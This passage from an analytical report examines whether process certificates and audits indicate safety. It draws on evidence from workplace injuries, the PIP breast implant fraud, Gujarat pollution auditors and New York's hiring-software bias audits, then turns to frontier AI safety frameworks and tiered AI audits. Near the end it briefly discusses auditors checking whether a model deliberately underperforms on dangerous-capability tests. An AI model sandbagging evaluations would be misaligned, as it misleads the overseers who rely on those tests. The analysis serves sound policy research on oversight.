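The best evidence in favour of certification concerns workplace injuries. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. According to *ISO 45001* (2022), an interview published by the certification company LRQA, ten certification bodies supplied just over 1,300 certifications. The Bureau's injury survey goes to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and private employers who receive it must reply by law. Because it covers only a sample of workplaces, many certified sites probably never appeared in it. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* puts the number of certified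 sites in the study at roughly 300.

Viswanathan and colleagues paired sites certified to OHSAS 18001 with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. If a certified site went from ten cases a year to seven while its uncertified match went from ten to nine, they would attribute two of the three avoided cases to certification, because the third would probably have been avoided anyway. They estimate that certification cut injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases in which the worker moved to another job or to restricted duties by 24 per cent. The second figure helps to rule out the possibility that certified employers had merely learned to give injured people light duties instead of time off.

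Canadian results are more mixed. In several provinces, an employer can earn a Certificate of Recognition (COR) by passing an audit of its safety management. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that certified firms in British Columbia and Alberta reduced their injury rates by 12 to 14 per cent more than uncertified firms did. *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to…* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) compares 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 matched uncertified firms between 2009 and 2020. The rate of injuries that led to lost working time fell 28 per cent further in the certified firms, but other injuries fell no further than in the uncertified firms.

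The Ontario average also hides large differences. Macpherson and McLeod found the strongest effects in larger firms, in recently certified firms and in construction. They found no effect outside construction, so the 28 per cent average would mislead a buyer assessing a certified warehouse. They caution that even the construction result may partly reflect differences between firms that they couldn't measure.

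ISO 9001 is the standard most closely related to the quality-management standard for the EU AI Act. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) followed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. These results count against the idea that ISO 9001 is pure paperwork, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because a company can grow quickly while selling a dangerous product.

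### Whether certificates make firms safer or safer firms get certificates

Certified firms may have fewer accidents because certification improved them (a treatment effect) or because careful firms were more likely to seek certification (a selection effect). The American data show both. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) gives figures for the selection effect from an earlier version of the study by Viswanathan and colleagues. Each additional injury or illness case was associated with 21 per cent lower odds that a site would adopt the standard within two years, and each additional case serious enough to keep someone off work was associated with 36 per cent lower odds.

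In Denmark, the whole difference in severe accidents between certified and uncertified workplaces may exist because safer workplaces were more likely to become certified. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, used a national insurance register to compare 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. The certified workplaces already had 14 per cent fewer severe accidents than the others two years before certification, and 15 per cent fewer three years after it. The researchers found no improvement in the rate of all reportable accidents either.

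Those figures are hard to reconcile with a 20 per cent effect. If certification had cut severe accidents by a fifth from the level two years earlier, the Danish workplaces would have ended up about 31 per cent below their comparison group, which is outside the study's 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 25 per cent below. But the starting figure is uncertain, and the American study also counted milder injuries. Dyreborg and colleagues also point out that firms may have improved while preparing for certification, more than two years before they got it. If so, the standard did some good, but the study began too late to detect it. Accident records from five or six years before certification could show whether this happened.

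The direction of selection also varies. In the LRQA interview, Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee on occupational health and safety, mentions two smaller Spanish studies in which firms seeking certification had worse accident rates than other firms. A firm with a bad record may want a certificate because its customers have started to ask questions. Bureau Veritas, which sells certification, nevertheless wrote in April 2022 that the American study "eliminates all doubt". The study was still a working paper then, and the Danish results appeared two years later.

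Whether certification reduces incidents or safer developers are just more likely to get certified matters more to a regulator than to a customer. Suppose certified AI developers had six serious incidents for every ten at uncertified ones, and the ratio was the same before they were certified. A bank choosing a supplier would still have reason to prefer a certified developer. But a government that required every developer to get certified would prevent no incidents, and the bank could no longer use certificates to identify safer developers because careless ones would have them too.

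### Certificates without the practices

A company can pass its audits without changing much about how it works. Organisational researchers call this decoupling, and it is one possible explanation for why studies of the same standard disagree.

*Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* (Yin and Schmeidler, 2008) analysed 356 responses to a survey sent to 3,196 American holders of ISO 14001 certificates. About 40 per cent of the facilities said they had built the standard into their daily operations to a large or very large extent, and almost 11 per cent admitted making little or no effort to do so. The facilities' own environmental managers answered the survey and had reason to exaggerate their efforts, so the true share making little or no effort may be higher.

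Facilities that used the standard in daily work reported more environmental improvement, and so did those that set measurable goals and tracked progress towards them. ISO 14001 doesn't prescribe a level of performance, so each facility decided how ambitious its goals were. The association was stronger for goals and tracking. On a five-point scale, a facility that scored one point higher on these scored about 0.3 points higher on improvement, compared with 0.2 for daily use. Managers supplied all these ratings, and a manager who takes pride in the system may rate both its use and its results too highly.

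According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), Aravind and Christmann (2011) also separated facilities that had implemented ISO 14001 well from those that had put little work into it. The first group performed better than uncertified facilities, while the second performed no differently from them. The advantage disappeared when Aravind and Christmann pooled all the certified facilities, and an outsider who sees only the certificate cannot tell the two groups apart.

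Ferron Vilchez's own study is less convincing. It uses a survey of 1,961 factories in seven countries and classes a factory's behaviour as "symbolic" if its managers cared greatly about corporate image but reported improvement in no more than two of five environmental impacts. Ferron Vilchez concludes that such behaviour makes a factory more likely to adopt ISO 14001. But 24 per cent of certified factories in the survey behaved this way, compared with 29 per cent of uncertified ones. The conclusion depends on the statistical model, and the raw figures give no reason to think that certificate holders were especially insincere.

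Studies of pollution itself also disagree. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 66 Swedish manufacturers with an environmental management system and 50 without one over 12 years. After accounting for improvements firms had made before adopting the standard, it found no statistically significant difference in any of six environmental areas. With so few firms, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) found evidence that certification reduced toxic releases from large American makers of transport equipment.

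Decoupling is probably not the usual case. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces for *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (2022) and found that certified ones generally reported more safety work of every kind, practical prevention as well as procedures. But one small group of certified workplaces made considerably less effort than uncertified ones, and another had plenty of procedures and little prevention. Certification was therefore some evidence of a Danish workplace's likely safety effort, but it didn't exclude the worst employers.

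Auditors can often tell good implementation from bad, but the certificate doesn't show how well a firm did. A firm needs an audit score of at least 80 per cent to get a Canadian Certificate of Recognition (COR). Link2Build's *Measuring the 'COR effect'* reports that firms scoring 96 per cent or more had clearly and consistently lower injury rates than firms that scored the minimum. Performance on six of the audit's fourteen elements, including hazard control, training and inspections, explained most of the difference. Customers would learn more from the scores on those six elements than from the certificate. High scorers may have been safer to begin with, but their scores would be just as useful for choosing between firms.

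### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded in 1991, sold breast implants around the world. Because the implants were medical devices, PIP needed a notified body to assess them before it could sell them in the EU. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, and chose a procedure based on PIP's quality-management system. TÜV Rheinland assessed that system and examined design documents that specified an approved medical silicone gel.

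For years, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. Between November 1998 and November 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times and announced every visit in advance. PIP staff hid the unapproved material and showed the auditors falsified records. In those ten years, TÜV Rheinland did not test an implant or inspect PIP's business records. The business records were an obvious place to look, because they could show whether PIP had bought enough approved gel to fill the implants it made.

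French surgeons began reporting unusual numbers of ruptures. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medicines regulator visited the factory, found the unapproved gel and stopped sales. By then, an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women had received PIP implants. Later official reviews found no sign that the gel caused cancer, but concluded that the implants ruptured at least twice as often as other implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

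Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's records or products. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. In February 2017, in case C-219/15, the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and left national law to decide when a patient could claim damages.

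An auditor therefore had a duty to investigate only if it had a warning, and one that reviews the manufacturer's documents during announced visits is unlikely to get one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because there was no evidence that TÜV Rheinland had had such a warning.

A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and owed compensation to some of the women. TÜV Rheinland has maintained throughout that it was a victim of the fraud. That is true, but it is only a partial defence, because the company was hired to check whether PIP was doing what its documents described.

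The EU changed the law more decisively than the courts did. In 2013, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits and check samples of products. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, made this compulsory for makers assessed through their quality systems. A notified body must now audit such a maker at least once a year and visit without warning at least once every five years. During the unannounced visit, it must normally test samples from the production line or devices taken from the market. For the riskiest devices, including breast implants, it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of devices made, which PIP could hardly have passed.

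The PIP case, which critics of process assurance often cite, supports a narrower criticism than they sometimes draw from it. The approved design was sound enough, but patients received implants that didn't match the documents. In an AI evaluation this would be a failure of identity, and process assurance is supposed to be good at confirming identity. A stricter audit of PIP's process, with surprise visits and a look at the purchase ledger, would probably have exposed the fraud without any research into what silicone does to the body. An equivalent audit of Tarn would compare the hash of the tested model with that of the model answering customers, on a day that Tarn doesn't choose.

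### Auditors who measured pollution and misreported it

Testing more products may not be enough to prevent failures like PIP, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why. Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who sample air and waste water and report the readings to the state's pollution regulator. These auditors were collecting substantive evidence of harm, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

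Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. About half stayed in the existing system. For the rest, the experiment changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
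- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the difference is unlikely to have come from honest firms happening to get the new contracts.

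Pollution then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations at the factories with the reformed audits, compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. Accurate measurement worked here because the regulator acted on it. The regulator reserved its severest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations, so the heaviest polluters had the most to fear from a truthful report.

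The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it can't show which had the most effect. It does show that a measurement can be as corrupt as a paper audit. The Gujarat auditors wrote down false readings themselves, whereas the laboratories fooled by Volkswagen's software reported theirs honestly. If Tarn chose and paid a laboratory to run its cyber test, and the model scored 42 per cent against a danger threshold of 40, the laboratory would have a similar reason to report 38.

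More frequent visits alone don't solve the problem. In a related experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, Duflo and colleagues doubled how often the regulator's own inspectors visited factories and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly. The researchers concluded that inspectors were already using their judgement to find the worst polluters, and the random visits mostly turned up violations too small for the regulator to punish.

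### What AI assurance has adopted

The companies that got the most from management standards used them in daily work and measured themselves against goals. An AI auditor can look for both, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to set thresholds before they test. But a customer can't tell from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or from an ISO 14001 one, whether the holder barely passed or did very well. The Canadian results suggest that publishing audit scores would be an easy improvement. Somebody would then have to check whether high scorers have fewer incidents, since nobody yet knows which elements of an AI audit predict safety.

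Some AI schemes include tests of the product itself. AIUC-1 requires them every quarter, far more often than medical-device law does. Under the AI Act, a notified body may test a system during its periodic audits but doesn't have to, and the Act doesn't require surprise visits. European legislators therefore gave AI assessors a duty closer to the one in *Schmitt* than to the one they had already imposed on assessors of breast implants. Surprise checks should be easier for AI, because an auditor with an ordinary customer account can send test questions to a model at any time without a site visit.

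AI assurance has adopted least from the reformed audits in Gujarat. The six American companies that promised the White House they would hire external auditors will choose those auditors themselves. Under the AI Act, providers pay their notified bodies and usually choose them, although the Commission chooses for products such as Tarn Match. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body and doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it needs their cooperation to test models before release. Neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires a second tester to repeat a random sample of an auditor's measurements, even though rerunning an AI test costs far less than sending an engineer up a chimney to repeat a measurement.

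The American injury study was possible because employers must answer a government survey in the same format whether or not they are certified. No equivalent survey exists for AI. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, but a researcher would also need to know how heavily people used each system, and would need the same figures from uncertified companies. Until somebody collects this data, nobody can tell whether ISO/IEC 42001 prevents a fifth of all AI incidents or none.

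## The argument that process certificates displace safety evidence

Some critics think certificates can do harm by taking the place of evidence that would have shown whether a system is dangerous. The idea predates AI certification. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. These organisations were too complex for auditors to inspect directly, so auditors increasingly checked each organisation's own system of controls. Power argued that such audits can reassure the public while revealing little about the quality of the work, and that organisations reshape their work to make it easier to audit.

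Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied a similar worry to AI in 2022 under the name "audit washing", in which an inadequate audit gives false assurance and so provides cover for a harmful practice. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, list it among the dangers of bias audits for hiring software. Audit washing is a complaint about misleading appearances. The substitution argument goes further and holds that the public loses evidence it would otherwise have had:

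1. It is cheaper and easier to check that a company followed its procedures than to find out whether its system is dangerous.
2. Buyers, regulators and courts read a certificate about procedures as a sign of safety.
3. Developers therefore put effort into the certificate.
4. This effort comes out of safety evidence that they would otherwise have produced.
5. Therefore, certificates leave the public with less safety evidence than it would have had without them.

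The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how rewarding one task can draw effort away from another that is harder to measure. In a simple version of their model, Tarn puts effort *c* into certificates and *e* into safety evidence, and buyers reward each unit at rates *p* and *q*. The effort costs Tarn (*c*² + *e*²)/2 + *gce*. The number *g*, between −1 and 1, is positive if the two tasks compete for the same engineers and negative if each makes the other easier. As long as Tarn does some of both, its most profitable choice is:

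*e* = (*q* − *gp*) / (1 − *g*²)

Suppose *q* is 6 and the tasks compete, with *g* at 0.5. If the reward for certificates doubles from 4 to 8, safety evidence falls from 5.3 units to 2.7. If the tasks help each other, with *g* at −0.5, the same change raises safety evidence from 10.7 units to 13.3. But if buyers who see a certificate also lose interest in test results, so that *q* drops from 6 to 1, safety evidence falls to 6.7 units, even though the certificate has made testing easier. The argument can therefore hold even when the tasks don't compete for engineers' time, if buyers mistake a certificate about procedures for evidence of safety.

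### Checking procedures is easier, but not always cheaper

Timesheets can show an auditor that Tarn's engineers did their two days of elicitation, but not whether a determined attacker would get much more out of Tarn-4.

The claim about cost is weaker. A certificate can cost millions, as Microsoft's did for Windows 2000, while one run of an existing safety test can cost less than $200. The expensive parts of safety testing are building a realistic test and interpreting its results. Once someone has done both, repeating the test may be cheaper than auditing the company's procedures.

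### How people read certificates

Sellers' descriptions of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates range from Snode's accurate account to Aventra's promise that clients could skip their own reviews. When Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, it correctly said that the certificate covered its management system, although the headline used the phrase "responsible AI". These announcements show what sellers hope customers will conclude. Customers seldom publish their reasons for choosing a supplier, and no published experiment appears to have tested how they interpret an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

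Research suggests that people often misread other kinds of assurance. In a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 52 per cent of American internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. A privacy policy only has to describe what the company does with the information, which may include selling it.

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin reported in 2011 that 39 per cent of American adults thought the Food and Drug Administration approves only "extremely effective" drugs. They also asked people to choose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown only to lower cholesterol and the other shown to prevent heart attacks. Among people who read a short explanation of the difference, 71 per cent chose the second drug, compared with 59 per cent of those who did not read it. A sentence on a certificate saying what the certifier did not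 test might help in the same way. But the participants were members of the public, and a bank's procurement staff may read certificates more carefully.

Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied American federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 for *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They found that judges increasingly treated anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether the procedures worked. A judge could easily treat a certified AI management system the same way.

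Legislators have been more careful about relying on process compliance alone. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised risk-management framework such as ISO/IEC 42001, but only if they had also found and fixed the violation. The EU's presumption of conformity doesn't stop authorities from acting against a dangerous system.

### New York City's bias audits

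The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows employers to use certain software to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The law does not require the audit to reach any particular result. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

Suppose an employer in Manhattan uses Tarn Hire, which advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The auditor divides the women's rate by the men's to get an "impact ratio" of 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no such limit, so the employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using Tarn Hire unless another law stops it. In the city's own sample audit, of a tool that scores "culture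 fit", the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, though the data include only 12 of them.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. The others may not have been breaking the law, because New York City's Local Law 144 covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gave its score slightly more weight would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs a score, so they can't tell whether an employer that published no audit needed one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of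 the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues suggest that clients did this because a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more than the fines under Local Law 144, which could reach $547,500 a year at most.

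Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier finding than it seems, because each report contains many ratios, about 30 on average in the 2024 study. If 2.3 per cent of ratios fell below 0.8 independently of one another, about half of such reports would contain at least one.

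Both figures are uncertain because in 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all these applicants belonged to one group, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the known ones, 28 per cent could have been below 0.8.

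The calculation that the law prescribes can also miss bias. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare how often each group scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply through Tarn Hire, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the rate men do, a ratio of 0.33.

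People still presented the audits as proof of fairness. Gerchick and colleagues quote news reports from 2023 that employers would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" despite lacking demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. This is good evidence that journalists and sellers misread audits, or misdescribe them, but it doesn't show how many applicants or employers believed these claims.

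The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit, according to a notice reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these bias audits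 and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

Stricter enforcement would produce more audits and notices, but it wouldn't make anyone fix a biased tool, because an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 has complied with Local Law 144. Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has not only required notice but also expressly prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

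New York's experience supports the claim that people read too much into an audit, but it fits the rest of the substitution argument poorly. Few employers put visible effort into getting an audit, since skipping one carried little risk and publishing one could harm them. The employers that paid for audits and hid them had produced evidence about bias, but the public couldn't see it.

### Would the evidence have existed anyway?

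The claim that certificates displace safety evidence assumes that developers would otherwise have produced it. If buyers don't reward safety evidence, a developer may produce none, and a certificate then has nothing to displace. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that Local Law 144 increased public information about hiring tools. Some vendors had already gone further voluntarily. In 2021, Christo Wilson and colleagues published an audit of a hiring tool sold by pymetrics, for which they examined the source code. If such studies became rarer once a simpler audit satisfied the law, that would be displacement, but nobody appears to have counted them.

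This reply is strongest for companies that would never have tested their systems. It is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already test for dangerous abilities and publish many of the results. They could do less of both if customers and governments start to accept a certificate instead.

Auditing may also lead to more investigation. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 people involved in New York's audits. Several said the law had given them an opening to help clients with data governance and staff training. One described clients who were "frugal" with their data at first but gave full access after early results suggested a problem. Another compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with the belief that they had handed over the wrong data. The interviewees sell these services and have reason to describe them favourably, but their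 accounts are plausible, because an employer who has never calculated an impact ratio may not know there is anything to investigate.

Some employers stopped using the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used them for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported others doing the same even though the city had taken no enforcement action. It isn't clear that applicants gained, because the human recruiters who replaced the software might be more biased and don't have to be audited.

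### Records that others can use

Defenders of process assurance also value the records it leaves. The city requires each summary to give the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues needed that number to work out how far the published ratios could be wrong. METR couldn't have counted the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face without records of what the agents had done. Someone who later suspects harm can use such records to answer questions the original auditor didn't ask.

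Records are useful only if they remain available. Some New York employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the earlier audit. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their analysis because it was removed from the website before they could verify their copy of the data. They recommend that the enforcing agency run a public archive. This would cost little and make this defence of process assurance much stronger.

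### Faithful testing as a precondition

A test is useful only if somebody runs it properly. Checking that they did adds more when the test is good, as the worked example of 1,000 models showed. On this view, anyone who wants better safety evidence should also want process assurance.

Some of the New York audits needed much more process assurance. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An auditor can correctly calculate impact ratios from random numbers and learn nothing about the tool. Requiring someone to check where the scores came from would have exposed this. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city instead largely lets auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.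 One auditor told Groves and colleagues how easy it would be to pick rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results".

This is a good reason to do both kinds of work, but it doesn't show that companies will do both. If buyers are satisfied once they know that Tarn ran its test faithfully, Tarn gains little by building a better test.

### If nobody can yet prove safety

The last reply is that critics compare certificates with evidence nobody can supply, since testing cannot yet show that the most capable models will never contribute to a catastrophe. A government that accepted only proof of safety would have to ban such models or, more probably, check nothing. A modest audit at least trains auditors and gives legislators something to improve. One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed called Local Law 144 "the first pancake", meaning a first attempt that is bound to turn out badly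 but is necessary for later ones.

This is a strong reply for the most capable models, but a much weaker one for hiring tools, because New York could have set a limit. Employers already knew the four-fifths rule, and the city told auditors to calculate the ratio it applies to. Wright and colleagues think even an arbitrary minimum would have improved the law. But a minimum of 0.8 would give employers a reason to choose data that put the ratio just above 0.8, so the city would also need to check the data more closely.

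The reply also doesn't justify accepting whatever certificate is available. A government that can't get proof of safety can still require a developer to publish its weakest results or limit how widely it releases the model. A poor first audit is easier to defend if someone has a duty to replace it. Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, warn that it could become a "checkbox exercise" and want a separate body that can withdraw auditors' accreditation.

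### What would settle the question

To tell whether certificates displace safety work or encourage it, researchers would have to track developers' safety work before and after certificates became valuable to some of them. Suppose developers whose customers start to demand certificates cut their independent tests for dangerous abilities from ten per model to eight, while similar developers without that pressure go from ten to twelve. That would suggest that certificates displaced about four tests per model. If the first group had instead increased to fourteen, certificates would seem to have encouraged testing. The researchers would also need to judge the quality of the tests, because a company could replace two demanding tests with five weak ones.

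A simpler experiment could test how buyers read certificates. Researchers would give procurement staff a file about an AI supplier, randomly assigning them to receive it with no certificate, with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or with the same certificate plus a sentence saying that the certifier had not tested the model. They would then count how many people in each group asked for test results. If the plain certificate reduced requests and the added sentence restored them, a change of wording would prevent much of the harm.

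Nobody appears to have published either study for AI. The closest evidence is the Danish survey, in which certified workplaces generally reported more prevention as well as more procedures. This is more consistent with procedures complementing prevention than replacing it, but careful employers may do more of both anyway.

Local Law 144 can't settle whether process certificates displace safety evidence, because nobody knows which employers it covers or what they tested before it took effect. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which could supply some of this information if it collects employers' unpublished audits. The EU offers a better opportunity because its rules for high-risk systems such as Tarn Hire don't begin until December 2027, which gives researchers about a year to record how much safety testing developers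 do without them.

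## Audits and safety cases that combine process with evidence about the model

A certificate for Tarn's procedures leaves out most of what a customer needs to know about Tarn-4. Under several newer designs, outsiders would examine the procedures and the model together, or developers would have to write out the whole argument from test result to verdict. These designs differ in how many of the six claims they can support.

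### Checking a company against its own safety framework

By May 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks describing how they will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. A typical framework names some dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them and promises safeguards if a model crosses one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company keeps these promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer check. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to commissioning such reviews.

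Suppose Tarn's framework promises a cyber test before every release, two days of elicitation, and a board vote if the score exceeds 40 per cent. A reviewer would look for the test logs, the timesheets and the minutes of the vote. Such a review can support claims about identity, execution and reporting, to the extent that Tarn has made promises about them. Interviews may reveal more, because employees sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers.

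Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm such as METR. Accounting firms know how to conduct compliance reviews but know little about the most advanced AI, and the reverse is true of evaluation firms. Homewood and colleagues also describe a much weaker "minimalist" option, in which an accounting firm would work alone, using public documents and organisation charts. The company would announce only that a review had taken place, which it could truthfully do even if it had failed.

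Homewood and colleagues would use a separate "adequacy review" to judge whether a framework is good enough. Without one, compliance proves little, because a company that promises little can easily comply. If Tarn had promised only that it "may consider" delaying a dangerous release, it could release anything without breaking that promise. They warn that checking such vague commitments could become box-ticking, and they want companies to specify what would trigger each action.

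*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall, with 75 per cent for governance, which covers who makes decisions, but only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk.

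These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The scores matter partly because governments have begun to enforce the promises. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. Such fines encourage companies to keep their commitments, but may also encourage them to make fewer.

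A breach can also matter little for safety. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully followed its framework during the first year. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to provisional tests. It also acknowledged that standard techniques might have drawn slightly better performance from its models in some evaluations. Anthropic judged that these problems posed minimal risk at most. The delay was the clearest breach, but weak elicitation deserved more attention because it makes a dangerous model more likely to pass, and a reviewer who checked only deadlines would have missed it.

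### Four levels of frontier audit

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that both check a company's statements and test models. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much an auditor examined and how far readers can rely on the conclusion. The table gives their January 2026 estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities, some attempts to defeat safeguards, interviews with key staff | In use |
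| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, safety cases, incident records, staff from several teams | Repeating a sample of the company's evaluations, investigating deliberate underperformance, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant safety communications | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
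| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, and inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, hardware checks and rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Even an AAL-1 auditor tests the model, which a certifier of management systems need not do. The auditor knows less about the process, because at this level it relies largely on what the company tells it. It might discover that Tarn-4 writes working attack code without learning that Tarn had discarded two unfavourable runs.

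An AAL-2 auditor could catch that kind of selective reporting by repeating some of Tarn's evaluations. Investigating whether the model deliberately underperforms would support the claim of measurement, and comparing the audited model with the deployed one would support the claim of identity. An auditor who repeats only a sample of the evaluations can still miss cherry-picked results. If Tarn had cherry-picked the results of four of its forty evaluations last year, an auditor who repeated eight at random would have about a 39 per cent chance of missing all four.

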